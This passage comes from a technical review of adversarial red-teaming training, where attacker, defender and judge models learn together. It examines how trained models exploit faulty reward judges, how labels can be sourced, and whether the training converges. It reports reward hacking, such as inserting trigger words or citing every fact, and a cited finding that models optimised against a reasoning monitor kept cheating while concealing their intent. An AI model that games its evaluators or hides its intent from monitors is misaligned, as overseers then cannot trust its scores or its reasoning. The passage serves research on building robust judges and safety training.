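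The researchers built these exploits themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that a defender would find them in training. Self-RedTeam used WildGuard for its reward, but the HarmBench classifier also flagged fewer answers as harmful after training. Harmless text before and after an answer didn't fool the HarmBench classifier, so Self-RedTeam's improvement probably didn't come from that trick.

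### Random errors and repeatable ones

Several experiments from 2026 show more directly which scoring errors a model learns to exploit. Each trains a single model against a fixed scorer, with no attacker or defender, on tasks where researchers can calculate the right score or approximate it with a reference judge. An undeserved reward corresponds to a harm judge's false positive for an attacker and its false negative for a defender.

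In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues trained models on decimal arithmetic and added errors to an otherwise exact checker. Random errors slowed learning but barely changed the final result. Rejecting correct answers in one format had the same effect, because the model learned to avoid that format.

Undeserved rewards that the model could earn repeatedly did lasting damage. When the checker accepted answers that were merely close, almost every answer earned a reward by about step 50, and the model stopped improving because it had little left to learn from. When the checker accepted anything containing the word "Certainly", the model put the word in front of mostly correct working, and its accuracy levelled off early. When the trigger word was "python", the model wrote imitation code followed by an arbitrary number, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

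The checker's initial error rate didn't predict these outcomes. One pattern of errors caused a collapse, while a version with strictly more errors caused only a plateau. This weakens the argument that a fixed judge is easy to validate, because validators also have to use the labelled sample to check whether the errors follow a pattern the model can learn.

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) compared a wider range of scorer faults. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain which facts caused an access-control system to allow or block a request, a task for which a program can compute the exact answer. They ran 150 training steps against each faulty scorer and used an exact scorer to track the model's true score, which began at 0.731. Where the table gives two figures, they come from two runs.

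| Scorer used as the reward | True score after training |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Missing one of the system's rules | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model picks out the reasons given | 0.865 |
| Cannot distinguish some related facts | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Random errors on 5% of facts | 0.821 |
| Checks only the final decision | 0.714 |
| Rewards relevant reasons, ignores irrelevant ones | 0.692 |
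| Random errors on 15% of facts | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Rewards any set of reasons sufficient for the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Random errors on 30% of facts | 0.641 |

The model exploited the two scorers that didn't penalize irrelevant reasons. It learned to cite nearly every fact, in one case eight when only three mattered. With the scorer that accepted any sufficient set, its reward ended at 0.940 in one run while its true score fell to 0.667. With the scorer that checked only the final decision, almost every answer earned full marks, so the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps.

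Random errors did more harm here than in the arithmetic experiment, perhaps because they corrupted most of the scores. Each request has ten facts, so an error rate of 15% per fact affects about 80% of scores. The runs were also short, so a model that was only learning more slowly might have caught up later.

Three faults did little or no harm: missing a rule, confusing related facts, and using a language model to pick out the reasons. Scorers with these faults often gave the wrong score but usually ranked better answers above worse ones. Training methods like GRPO compare answers within a group, so the order matters more than the exact scores. This is evidence against retraining a judge simply because it is out of date. But the language-model result comes from a single run, and finding the reasons stated in a short explanation is easier than judging harm.

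The researchers repeated the experiment with different software and models. The scorer that accepted any sufficient set reduced the true score in all ten repeat runs, but by only 0.017 to 0.096, compared with about 0.22 in the original experiment. None of the several explanations they tested accounted for the difference.

### Which error comes first

A model can exploit an error only if it sometimes produces the kind of answer that triggers it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine this with the judge's error rate in a quantity they call exposure:

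$$\text{rewarded exploits per step}=N\cdot p\cdot\text{FPR}$$

A pattern earns about N × p × FPR undeserved rewards per training step, where N is the number of answers in the step, p is the share that contain the pattern, and FPR is the share of those that the judge wrongly accepts. With 256 answers per step, a pattern that appears in 4% of answers and is wrongly accepted 30% of the time earns about three rewards. One that appears in 0.3% of answers and is wrongly accepted 90% of the time earns fewer than one, so the model should exploit the first pattern sooner.

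They tested this by training a small mathematics model against seven judges, most of which sometimes accepted nonsense such as a lone bracket. The model exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs, and the first pattern it exploited always had the highest exposure. The judge's error rate alone identified that pattern in only six of the 12. High overall accuracy did not protect a judge either. One that was 97.9% accurate was exploited on hard problems in all three runs, while the 93.3% accurate model it was built from was exploited in one of three.

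However, only 19 of the original model's 174,760 answers contained one of these patterns, so Lyu and colleagues planted examples in its fine-tuning data. In three runs without planted examples, the model never exploited the judge in 300 steps. Many of a judge's errors may therefore be harmless because the model being trained never triggers them. A red-teaming attacker is probably more likely to trigger them, since developers reward it for variety and often give it a library of known tricks.

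All of the exploitation occurred on hard problems. Few other answers to these problems earned a reward, so each accepted exploit had about 2.6 times as much weight in training as on easy problems. An attacker facing a strong defender is in a similar position. Blocking an exploit may not help for long. When the researchers blocked the leading pattern in two runs, the model started exploiting another after only 10 or 20 steps.

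Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a judge known biases and measured how long a 4-billion-parameter model took to exploit them. The judge's score included a bonus for one superficial feature: certain words, a particular layout, phrases of blessing, or self-praise. They tested each feature on instruction-following and on medical questions. The model exploited the bonus in six of the eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. It generally started sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good answers, because training on the task itself then made the feature more common. The researchers suggest that the features in the other two settings were too rare, and that the model might have found them with longer training.

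Exploitation didn't always cancel out the benefits of training. On a medical benchmark, the untrained model scored 42.8, and training without a bonus raised this to 47.4. Training with the bonus for certain words still raised the score to 44.4, but training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

The effect of a judge's error also depends on how widely the error applies. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that accepted one wrong answer to each. They kept the error rate constant but varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Before training, about 13% of the model's rewarded answers were wrong. When each problem had its own wrong answer, training reduced this to 2.5%. When all 64 shared the same one, the average was 16%, and with a standard form of GRPO it rose by about 66 percentage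 points.

This happens because all of the problems train the same weights. If a wrong answer is rejected on most problems, training on them makes the model less likely to give it on the few where it is accepted. Training has no such corrective effect when the answer is accepted on every problem. The researchers then compared two repairs that removed the same number of errors. Removing the shared error left the model 8 percentage points more accurate than removing the scattered ones, and 38 points more accurate at a higher learning rate.

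This model had only about 100,000 parameters, so the figures won't apply to language models, but the distinction may. If a judge mislabels answers to one odd request, the error is isolated, and training on other requests may suppress it. WildGuard's failure when harmless text surrounds an answer is much more dangerous, because a defender could add such text to its answer to almost any request.

### A better judge with the same rubric

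A developer who wants to keep the judge fixed can start with a better one. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, each with a list of criteria for a good answer. The judge was either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, a panel of three frontier models checked the criteria that the judge had newly marked as satisfied, and the researchers counted those that all three rejected.

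With the weaker judge, the rejected share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The kinds of error barely changed during training, even with the weaker judge; the model exploited the same ones more often. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain. The panel may make some of the same errors as the training judges, so it could have missed some exploits, but the difference between the two judges is good evidence that a strong fixed judge can keep exploitation from growing.

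The stronger judge didn't fix problems with the criteria. On medical questions, the panel preferred the trained model's answers 85.8% of the time when it used the criteria, but preferred the original model's answers 78.4% of the time when it didn't. About 90% of the weight in the criteria went to things an answer should include, and very little went to things it should avoid. The trained model's answers became longer, more complete and less accurate.

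Harm rubrics can have the same fault, as the Microsoft rubric does when it rewards a thorough but harmless answer. Correcting this error would require changing the rubric, because a judge retrained to follow it more closely would still make the error.

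## Whether retraining works without reliable outside labels

A retrained judge can only become as good as its labels. Good labels are easy to get in mathematics, and the most direct comparison of a fixed scorer with an updated one comes from that field, although it involves only one trained model and no attacker.

### A scorer retrained at every step

Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, trained two small language models on 10,000 mathematics problems. Their scorer reads the problem, a reference answer and the model's solution, then gives a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the solution is to be correct. Each training step has two stages:

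1. The language model writes 16 solutions to each problem, the scorer scores them, and GRPO updates the language model.
2. A rule-based checker called Math-Verify compares the solutions' final answers with the reference. The program picks one solution that the checker accepts, and a helper model rewrites it to end in a wrong answer. Once the checker rejects the rewrite, the scorer trains on the pair.

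The scorer's loss in the second stage is

$$\ell=-\log\sigma\big(R(q,a,o^{+})-R(q,a,o^{-})\big)$$

Here q is the problem, a the reference answer, o⁺ the accepted solution and o⁻ the rewrite. R is the scorer's output, and σ turns the difference between the two scores into a number between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the scorer rates the accepted solution further above the rewrite.

This works only if the checker is right when it accepts a solution. On a test set of 549 correct and 549 incorrect solutions, 345 of the 360 it accepted were correct, a precision of 96%. It accepted only 63% of the correct solutions, because it often couldn't read answers in unusual formats. Its rejections are therefore much less reliable, and 204 of the 738 solutions it rejected were correct. Cooper also relies on a rejection to confirm that each rewrite is wrong. That is probably safe here, since each rewrite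 starts from a solution whose format the checker could read.

The table gives the average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.6% | 38.5% |
| Fixed scorer | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Updated scorer (Cooper) | 58.0% | 42.7% |
| Checker alone | 57.5% | 42.2% |

Starting around step 120, the fixed scorer's rewards rose to nearly 1 while the model's accuracy fell. With the updated scorer, rewards stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept improving. The paper reports an average of 38.91 for the fixed scorer on Qwen, but the five scores it lists average 29.17, so the collapse was worse than the reported average suggests.

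The updated scorer's accuracy on a standard test stayed near 89.7% throughout, so constant retraining didn't damage it. But the fixed scorer had scored 89.4% on the same test before the model exploited it badly. This test, like TriPlay-RL's, therefore didn't measure resistance to exploitation.

This is good evidence that updating a scorer can prevent a collapse. It is weaker evidence for using a learned scorer at all, because the checker alone was only about half a point behind on both models. Hong and colleagues report one figure per condition, so a gap that small could be noise. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of updating from the effect of fresh labels, because only the updated scorer received new labels from the checker during training. Retraining may have helped mainly by passing the checker's verdicts on to the language model.

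Hong and colleagues expect the approach to extend to any field where a program can verify some of the answers, and they list the need for such a program as a limitation. A developer with a program that could verify harm as reliably could use it as the judge instead of training one. Cooper would be more useful with a checker that is precise but covers only some kinds of harm. For example, a program can confirm that a defender leaked a password, but not that it coached a stalker. Cooper doesn't test whether labels for failures a program can confirm would help a judge recognize those it can't.

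### What could play the checker's part?

For harm, the candidates differ in what they cost and in how likely they are to repeat the judge's mistakes.

| Source of labels | Cost and speed | Coverage | Independence from the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Expensive and slow | Any answer, but they disagree on borderline ones | High, unless they see the judge's verdict first |
| Written policy | Cheap to revise, but someone has to apply it | Whatever its writers foresaw | Depends on who applies it |
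| Programmatic outcomes | Almost free and immediate | Definite events, such as a leaked key | High, with gaps of their own |
| Stronger model | Fairly cheap and fast | Any answer | Often low |
| Vote of several models | The combined cost of the voters | Any answer | Depends on how far the voters' errors overlap |

Programmatic outcomes are the best of these where they exist. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) points out that a compiler doesn't become a weaker checker as the model improves.

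Human annotators can cover far more cases, but their labels are noisy. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) trained models with the classifier Jev as the judge and had two annotators label 200 answers from the end of training. The annotators' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Jev had confidently passed ten answers whose final label was "harmful", but the two annotators did not agree on that label for any of the ten.

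Stronger models didn't settle these cases. GPT-4o-mini flagged none of the ten, while GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only one. The models may miss the same harms as Jev, or the human labels may be wrong. It is hard to tell which from ten borderline answers.

A second model can also make a judge worse if a developer treats the second model's verdicts as the truth. Of the answers that Jev confidently passed and Qwen3Guard rated controversial or worse, only 13.3% were harmful according to the final human labels. Counting an answer as harmful if either annotator said so raises the share to a third. Retraining Jev on Qwen3Guard's verdicts for these answers would have taught it mostly to flag harmless ones.

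A written policy can at least define what counts as harmful, and a developer can revise it in minutes. Baldo and colleagues automate the revision during training. A language model writes a list of penalties, concentrating on faults in the replies that training is currently reinforcing, and each penalty leaves the list once the chatbot stops triggering it. But the list never includes faults that this language model doesn't recognise, so the policy is only as independent as the model that writes and applies it.

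### When three labellers are wrong together

Voting is attractive because it seems to turn several mediocre labellers into a good one. Suppose three labellers are each wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two are wrong or all three are:

$$3(0.1)^2(0.9)+(0.1)^3=0.028$$

If three judges each mislabel 10% of cases and their errors are independent, taking the majority vote lowers the error rate to 2.8%. If they always make the same mistakes, the error rate stays at 10%.

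Real safety classifiers share some of their errors, but not all. On a public test set with 267 harmful answers, Lee and colleagues found that Jev confidently passed 30. Llama Guard 3 missed 15 of the same 30, compared with about three if errors were independent, and WildGuard missed 16. A majority vote of these three classifiers would therefore miss at least 16 of the 267 answers, or 6%, compared with about 3.7% for independent errors at the same rates. If the other overlaps are small, the vote would still miss fewer answers than any single classifier, each of which misses 11% or 12%, but the improvement would be smaller than with independent errors.

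The difference matters more once a model trains on the labels. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, studied it on mathematics problems, where they could compare the weight updates from faulty and correct labels. As in the earlier calculation for TriPlay-RL's judges, random errors weaken the training signal without changing its direction. If each yes-or-no reward flips at random with probability ε, the expected update is 1 − 2ε times the correct one, or 60% as large when ε is 20%.

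The researchers then flipped a similar share of labels by a rule, marking the longest correct solutions as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right. The table shows how closely the resulting update matched the correct one, where 1 means the same direction and a negative number means away from it. (Sampling error can push an estimate slightly above 1.)

| Labels flipped | At random | By the shared rule |
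|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

The same reasoning should apply to a judge trained on a panel's votes, like TriPlay-RL's, although the experiment didn't include such a judge. A panel that mislabels a fifth of the answers, with no pattern to its errors, could still train a decent judge. But if the panel marks harmful answers as safe whenever they open with a disclaimer, the judge would learn to do the same, even if the panel made fewer errors overall.

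### A judge trained on its own verdicts

The cheapest labels are the judge's own. Earlier, the update for a co-trained judge used v(x, y) for the label the judge should have given. If the old judge r_t supplies that label, the update becomes

$$r_{t+1}=\arg\min_r\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(r(x,y),\,r_t(x,y)\big)\big]$$

A judge already agrees perfectly with its own labels, so retraining on them does not correct its mistakes. Suppose it passes break-in instructions that open with a warning. Every such answer enters the training data labeled "safe", and the new judge learns to pass them too. Adding more data labeled the same way reinforces the error.

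Taking a vote among the judge's own repeated verdicts can entrench the error further. He and colleagues analyse training in which a model gets a reward for agreeing with its own majority answer. If p is the current probability of that answer, a full round of training moves it to

$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}$$

where β sets the penalty for moving away from the previous version of the model. In other words, each round multiplies the odds by the same factor. Say the factor is 2, and the judge calls the break-in instructions safe 60% of the time. The probability of that mistake then rises to 75%, 86% and 92% over three rounds. (In practice each update goes only part of the way.) A judge that was right 60% of the time would improve in just the same manner, so the outcome depends on where it started.

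He and colleagues found both effects in mathematics. Training on majority votes at first matched training on correct answers, but then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Even with their most stable settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps. They also trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a reward for confidence. For 22 of them, training only strengthened the answer the model already preferred, right or wrong. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also reports that such rewards are brittle and that only a model specialised in mathematics stayed stable under majority voting.

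The case for self-labelling is stronger than the formula suggests, because training on one problem affects the others. Wilson and colleagues looked at 76 problems on which a model's majority answer was wrong. Training on the whole batch of votes, including the wrong ones, still pushed the model towards the right answer on 82% of these problems. The mistakes were specific to each problem and largely cancelled out. Correct labels still worked better. After 20 steps, the share of test problems on which the majority of 64 answers was right had risen from 74.7% to 84.5% with correct labels and to 77.2% with votes.

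These experiments trained models to solve problems, not to judge harm, and such cancellation wouldn't remove the repeatable errors that attackers and defenders exploit.

### What URPO's referee learned from itself

Lu and colleagues come closer to a self-taught judge with URPO, in which one model writes answers and also scores them. Its training data has three parts. Mathematics and coding problems come with checkable answers. Sets of answers come with a ranking from people or other models, and the model's reward for scoring a set is

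$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the right order}-\text{pairs in the wrong order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

For three answers with one pair reversed, that is 1/3. The third part consists of open-ended instructions without labels. The model writes eight answers to each instruction, scores them, and uses the scores as the reward. It trains on the first two parts for 100 steps before it trains on any of the third.

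Lu and colleagues varied the mixture and tested the resulting scorers on RewardBench:

| Training data (7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5) | Safety score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 65.81 | 57.22 |
| Checkable problems and self-scored instructions | 61.35 | 62.39 |
| Ranked answers and self-scored instructions | 88.65 | 84.70 |
| Ranked answers and checkable problems | 87.36 | 85.15 |
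| Separate reward model | 86.89 | 83.55 |

When trained without ranked answers, the model became somewhat better at judging overall but worse at judging safety than before training. It beat the separate reward model once ranked answers were included. The 85.15 reported for URPO in the abstract comes from a run with no self-scored instructions, so it can't show that scoring its own answers made the model a better judge. The ranked answers account for most of the improvement, and self-scoring did little harm when they were present.

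Lu and colleagues conclude that self-generated rewards aren't enough "at least when starting from a base model". This may not apply to a red-teaming judge, which normally starts from a model that already has safety training. They also say that what's missing is human preference data, but their rankings came partly from AI systems, so the experiment supports the need for outside labels more than the need for human ones.

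### Does joint training need external grounding?

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes how a model adapts when its evaluator is repaired during training, because the repaired evaluator becomes part of what the model trains against. It cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor that read models' written reasoning was good at catching cheating on coding tasks. When training also optimised against the monitor, models learned to keep cheating while hiding their intent from it.

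The survey warns that without external grounding, the evaluator and the model can settle on shared shortcuts. It cites URPO as a demonstration and calls human preference data "a strict prerequisite". But URPO's comparison, which covered one base model, showed only that the judge was poor without ranked answers. It did not test for shortcuts shared between judging and writing.

The survey also describes an alternative in which the evaluator and the model compete instead of just adapting to each other, as in APO, a method that needs no new human labels at each step. Competition can find answers that the judge may have got wrong, but the correct verdicts still have to come from somewhere. DuoGuard's generator, for instance, competed with its classifier, and the labels came from existing public datasets. Adversarial training therefore reduces the number of new labels a developer needs, but the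 developer still depends on outside labels.

The strongest evidence against the survey's claim comes from Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. Their method, internal coherence maximization, has a pretrained model label a dataset without human verdicts. It starts with a few random labels, often eight, and then adds or revises labels one at a time to raise the score

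$$U(D)=\alpha\,P(D)-I(D)$$

P(D) measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, I(D) counts logical contradictions, and α sets their relative weight. A set of labels scores well if it reflects one concept that the model has already learned.

The researchers trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. A production reward model from Claude 4 Opus rated this assistant equal on average to one trained with human labels, but higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) applied the method to moral judgements and reached 71% to 75% accuracy, close to that of a reward model trained on human labels.

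A useful safety judge doesn't strictly need human labels if a capable pretrained model already has the right concept. The method fails when the model lacks that concept. When Wen, Ankner and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun, the method's labels were no better than chance. A developer's own rules, such as which chemistry questions to answer, could be just as impossible for the model to guess.

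The method is also harder to apply to harm. Labels are easy to predict if every example gets the same one, and the method relies on logic to rule this out. That works when the labels compare two answers, because each can't be better than the other, but it doesn't work when answers are labeled safe or harmful one at a time, because all of them could be safe. A harm judge would have to compare answers in pairs to get the same protection.

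*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested related methods under less favourable conditions. In one task, the methods had to rank malicious computer commands above safe ones after seeing training data that was at least 99% safe. A red-teaming loop with a strong defender produces similarly imbalanced data. No label-free method ranked a random malicious example above a random safe one more than 75% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. A method trained with labels on a much easier task, judging which of two numbers is larger, reached 87% with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 67% with a smaller one.

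The methods also assigned about as much confidence to political opinions as to arithmetic, and most picked up whatever feature was most prominent, such as whether a character agreed with an answer. Canavan and colleagues warn that without correct labels to test against, people might not notice such a failure until it causes serious damage.

### Spending a small labelling budget

Even a developer who trains the judge on model-made labels therefore needs some human labels. Labeling only the answers that the judge is least sure about would leave out many of the damaging errors, because the judge is often confident when it makes them. On the public test set, Jev missed 11% of the harmful answers while its confidence was above its threshold of 0.93. Raising the threshold to 0.99 cut this to 1.9%, but then 63% of all answers needed a second opinion.

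Disagreement with another judge is a better guide to which answers to label. Lee and colleagues found that about 13% of answers that one judge passed and another objected to were harmful, compared with 0.1% of those that both passed. Suppose the judge passes 10,000 answers late in training and a second judge objects to 200 of them. At those rates, labelling the 200 disputed answers would find about 27 harmful ones, while labelling 200 of the 10,000 at random would find fewer than one on average.

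People should still label some of the undisputed answers, because errors that both judges share appear only there. A small sample can miss many of these errors. If people label 100 undisputed answers and find nothing harmful, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, which here would mean nearly 300 harmful answers.

The developer should also keep some human labels out of the judge's training. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), developers tuned a judge on a small set of software projects until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time. On the full set, the same judge agreed only 51.9% of the time.

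A developer who can afford 600 human verdicts might have two people label each of 300 answers from late in training. A reasonable split would be 150 disputed answers and 75 undisputed ones for finding and repairing errors, and another 75, drawn from both groups, for testing the new judge. The disputed answers should include some that the judge flagged and the second judge passed, since the attacker is rewarded when the judge wrongly flags an answer. A few labels are enough to identify a pattern among similar answers, and the developer should start with patterns that earned high rewards. When the two annotators disagree, a third can decide by consulting the written policy. If the policy doesn't settle the case, the developer needs to clarify the policy before using that answer to retrain the judge.

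## Whether three-way training settles

Accurate labels improve the judge, but each improved judge also changes the rewards that the attacker and defender are training for. With a fixed judge, one score r defines the whole game, because the attacker pushes it up and the defender pushes it down. Once the judge learns too, each of the three models has its own loss to reduce:

$$L_A=-\mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big],\qquad L_D=\mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big],\qquad L_J=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(r_\phi(x,y),\,v(x,y)\big)\big]$$

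Here φ stands for the judge's weights and v for the label it trains on. The averages are over the attacker's prompts and the defender's answers. The attacker's and defender's losses still cancel, so the three losses sum to the judge's loss, and the three-way game isn't zero-sum.

A two-player zero-sum game has a single value. If both players can randomise over a finite set of texts, the highest score the attacker can guarantee equals the lowest score the defender can hold it to. A game with three separate losses has no such value, and it may have several equilibria with different scores. *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues, 2018) points out that any game can be made zero-sum by adding an imaginary player whose loss cancels all the others, so being zero-sum guarantees very little once there are more than two players. The paper also notes that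 without a single objective there is no single measure of progress. In three-way training, an average reward of 0.6 in round 3 is not directly comparable to 0.6 in round 8, because the judge has changed.

Adding the judge's objective doesn't necessarily keep training from settling. A judge that reproduces v on every possible answer has the lowest possible loss, whatever the attacker and defender write. If training reached that point, the judge would stop changing, and the attacker and defender would be playing a two-player game again. In practice, the judge trains only on text that the loop produces, so its accuracy depends on what the attacker and defender have written recently.

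Systems described as having an evolving judge can also differ quite a lot in how they reward each role and in what they change about the judge. In *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026), a Challenger writes tasks, a Solver answers them and a Judge learns to rank the answers. The Challenger loses reward for repeating itself, so even the contest between Challenger and Solver is "adversarial but not strictly zero-sum". *Multi-Agent Evolve* (2025) updates all three roles at once in one shared model, but its judge earns a reward only for the format of its output. *Hybrid Open-Ended Tri-Evolution Makes Better Deep Researcher* (2026) keeps the judge's weights fixed to save computing power and revises its rubrics instead.

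### Two players going in circles

Two players can fail to settle even in a very simple game. One controls x and wants f(x, y) = xy to be small, while the other controls y and wants it to be large. The equilibrium is at x = y = 0. Suppose both follow their gradients at the same moment, with steps of size η:

$$x'=x-\eta y,\qquad y'=y+\eta x$$

Squaring and adding the two gives

$$x'^2+y'^2=(1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2)$$

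Every step therefore takes the players further from the equilibrium, however small η is. With η = 0.1, each step multiplies the distance by √1.01, so after 500 steps it has grown about twelvefold. Mathematicians have known about this failure since at least 1983, according to *Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games* (2019).

Balduzzi and colleagues explain this by analogy with an orbit. The combined push on x and y is always at right angles to the line to the equilibrium, so infinitely small steps would circle it forever. Finite steps leave the circle at a tangent and spiral outwards.

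The spiral stops if the players take turns, with the second player seeing the new x before moving, because the quantity x² + y² − ηxy then stays constant. Starting from (1, 0) with steps of 0.1, the distance from the equilibrium never changes by more than 3%. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) proves that the players still never reach the equilibrium, although their average position approaches it. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) extends the result about averages to games in which players choose probabilities, as long as the equilibrium gives every option some probability. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) observes that people who trained generative adversarial networks had mostly used alternating steps, while theorists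 studied simultaneous ones.

Penalizing distance from a fixed point helps more. If the first player also incurs a penalty of 0.05x² and the second incurs 0.05y², the same 500 simultaneous steps shrink the distance from the equilibrium to about a twelfth of its starting value. Many language-model loops include a similar penalty for moving away from a reference version of the model. But the toy example overstates the benefit, because its reference point is the equilibrium. A defender's reference version is usually the model the developer wants to improve on, so a stronger penalty makes training steadier but also limits how much safer the defender can become.

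The numbers don't apply to language models, which have billions of weights and are trained with gradients estimated from sampled text and limits on the size of each update. Rewards are usually bounded, so the scores can't grow without limit as xy does. Balduzzi and colleagues add that games between neural networks may have no Nash equilibrium. Averaging is also harder, because a model with the average weights of many checkpoints won't necessarily behave like a mixture of them.

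*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026), which trains an attacker and defender on an outside judge's scores, says that its zero-sum form "stabilizes adversarial self-play". That form does prevent both players from raising their rewards together, but it isn't enough to make them settle. The toy game xy is also zero-sum, and its players don't settle.

### A judge with a short memory

A learning judge can add a cycle of its own. Suppose a judge has two weaknesses: it tends to flag harmless crime stories, and it tends to flag harmless safety warnings. Each round goes as follows:

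1. The attacker asks for whichever kind of text the judge gets wrong more often.
2. The defender loses reward for these answers and learns to refuse the requests.
3. People label the round's answers correctly, and the judge retrains.

Suppose retraining cuts the judge's error to 10% on any kind of text in its training data, while its error on any kind missing from the data returns to 80%. The table gives the error rates at the start of each round for a judge that retrains only on the latest round and for one that also keeps old cases.

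| Round | Latest only: stories | Latest only: warnings | Old cases kept: stories | Old cases kept: warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 80% | 10% | 80% |
| 3 | 80% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 10% | 80% | 10% | 10% |

Without old cases, the attacker alternates between stories and warnings indefinitely, and 80% of its harmless results earn a reward every time. The defender alternates too, learning to refuse stories in round 1, then writing them again in round 2, when the judge passes them, and refusing warnings instead. A developer who tested the judge on each round's own answers would see its error fall from 80% to 10% every time and might conclude that the repairs worked.

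Keeping old cases breaks the cycle in round 2, because the judge then trains on both kinds at once. It wouldn't help with a third weakness that the attacker hasn't found yet. If the stories had been labeled wrongly, keeping them would also preserve the mistake.

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, saw much the same thing in real training. Their system, RARO, uses one model as both policy and critic. The policy answers questions, and the critic compares each answer with an expert's and tries to identify the expert's, or calls a tie. The policy is rewarded when the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's. Half of the critic's examples come from the current batch and half from a store of past answers.

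On mathematics problems, the full method raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 29.6% to 41.3%. Without the stored answers, it reached only 35.4%. After about 300 steps the critic's reward began to swing severely, which Cai and colleagues attribute to the policy rotating through a fixed set of tricks that the critic kept forgetting. Eventually the critic rated everything a tie, and learning stopped. This is good evidence that a learning judge can forget and that old cases help. But RARO has no attacker, and its labels require nothing beyond the expert answers, because the program records the source of each answer.

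When Cai and colleagues trained a model to write poems, the rewards of both roles oscillated even with replay of stored answers, although quality rose overall. Training on harm is likely to behave more like training on poetry than on mathematics.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) report less clear-cut results in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They retrained a reward model over four rounds, each time on new answers from the chat model it was training, with a much larger reward model labelling the answers in place of humans. Retraining on all the data so far worked best but took more computation every round. A mixture of old and new data, limited to the size of one round, did only slightly better than the newest data alone. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from the amount of data, not from preventing the reward model from forgetting old cases. Forgetting may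 also have mattered less because each new reward model started from the same original weights.

J-Zero is the best sign that three-way training can keep working. Its Judge stays frozen while the Challenger and Solver train, then updates on their latest outputs. Chu and colleagues report improvement through at least ten rounds, whereas two systems without a learning judge got worse after two rounds. Keeping the Judge frozen throughout also gave weaker results overall. The Judge didn't seem to need old cases, perhaps because what it learns hardly changes. It learns to prefer the Solver's answers to the Challenger's, and answers built up from solved subproblems to answers written in one go. These are general preferences about quality, while a harm judge has to remember particular exploits. Hong and colleagues' mathematics scorer also stayed accurate, though it was retrained at every step. Retraining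 therefore risks forgetting but doesn't always cause it. However, neither system was judging harm, and ten good rounds don't show that training has settled.

### What the trouble looks like

Cycling is easy to mistake for healthy competition because the attacker's success rate can rise and fall in both, as it did in OpenAI's runs when each side adapted to the other. An old attack that starts working again is a sign of cycling, so a developer has to keep earlier attackers and test them on the current defender.

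A judge that forgets earlier training does well on the newest cases but worse on a saved set of older ones. Testing it only on the latest batch would hide the forgetting, as it did in the example with stories and warnings.

If one party learns too fast, the rewards stop varying. An attacker that always wins, or always loses, gets identical verdicts and so learns nothing. RARO's critic failed in a similar way when it didn't write out its reasoning before its verdict, calling every pair a tie. But the critic in the successful mathematics run also settled at about 70% ties, so ties aren't always a bad sign.

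Saved rewards go stale when the judge changes. A gap between the stored score and the current judge's score for the same answer shows that this has happened. RARO avoids the problem by storing only the answers and having the current critic judge them. DACE's running counts would need rescoring after each update to the judge.

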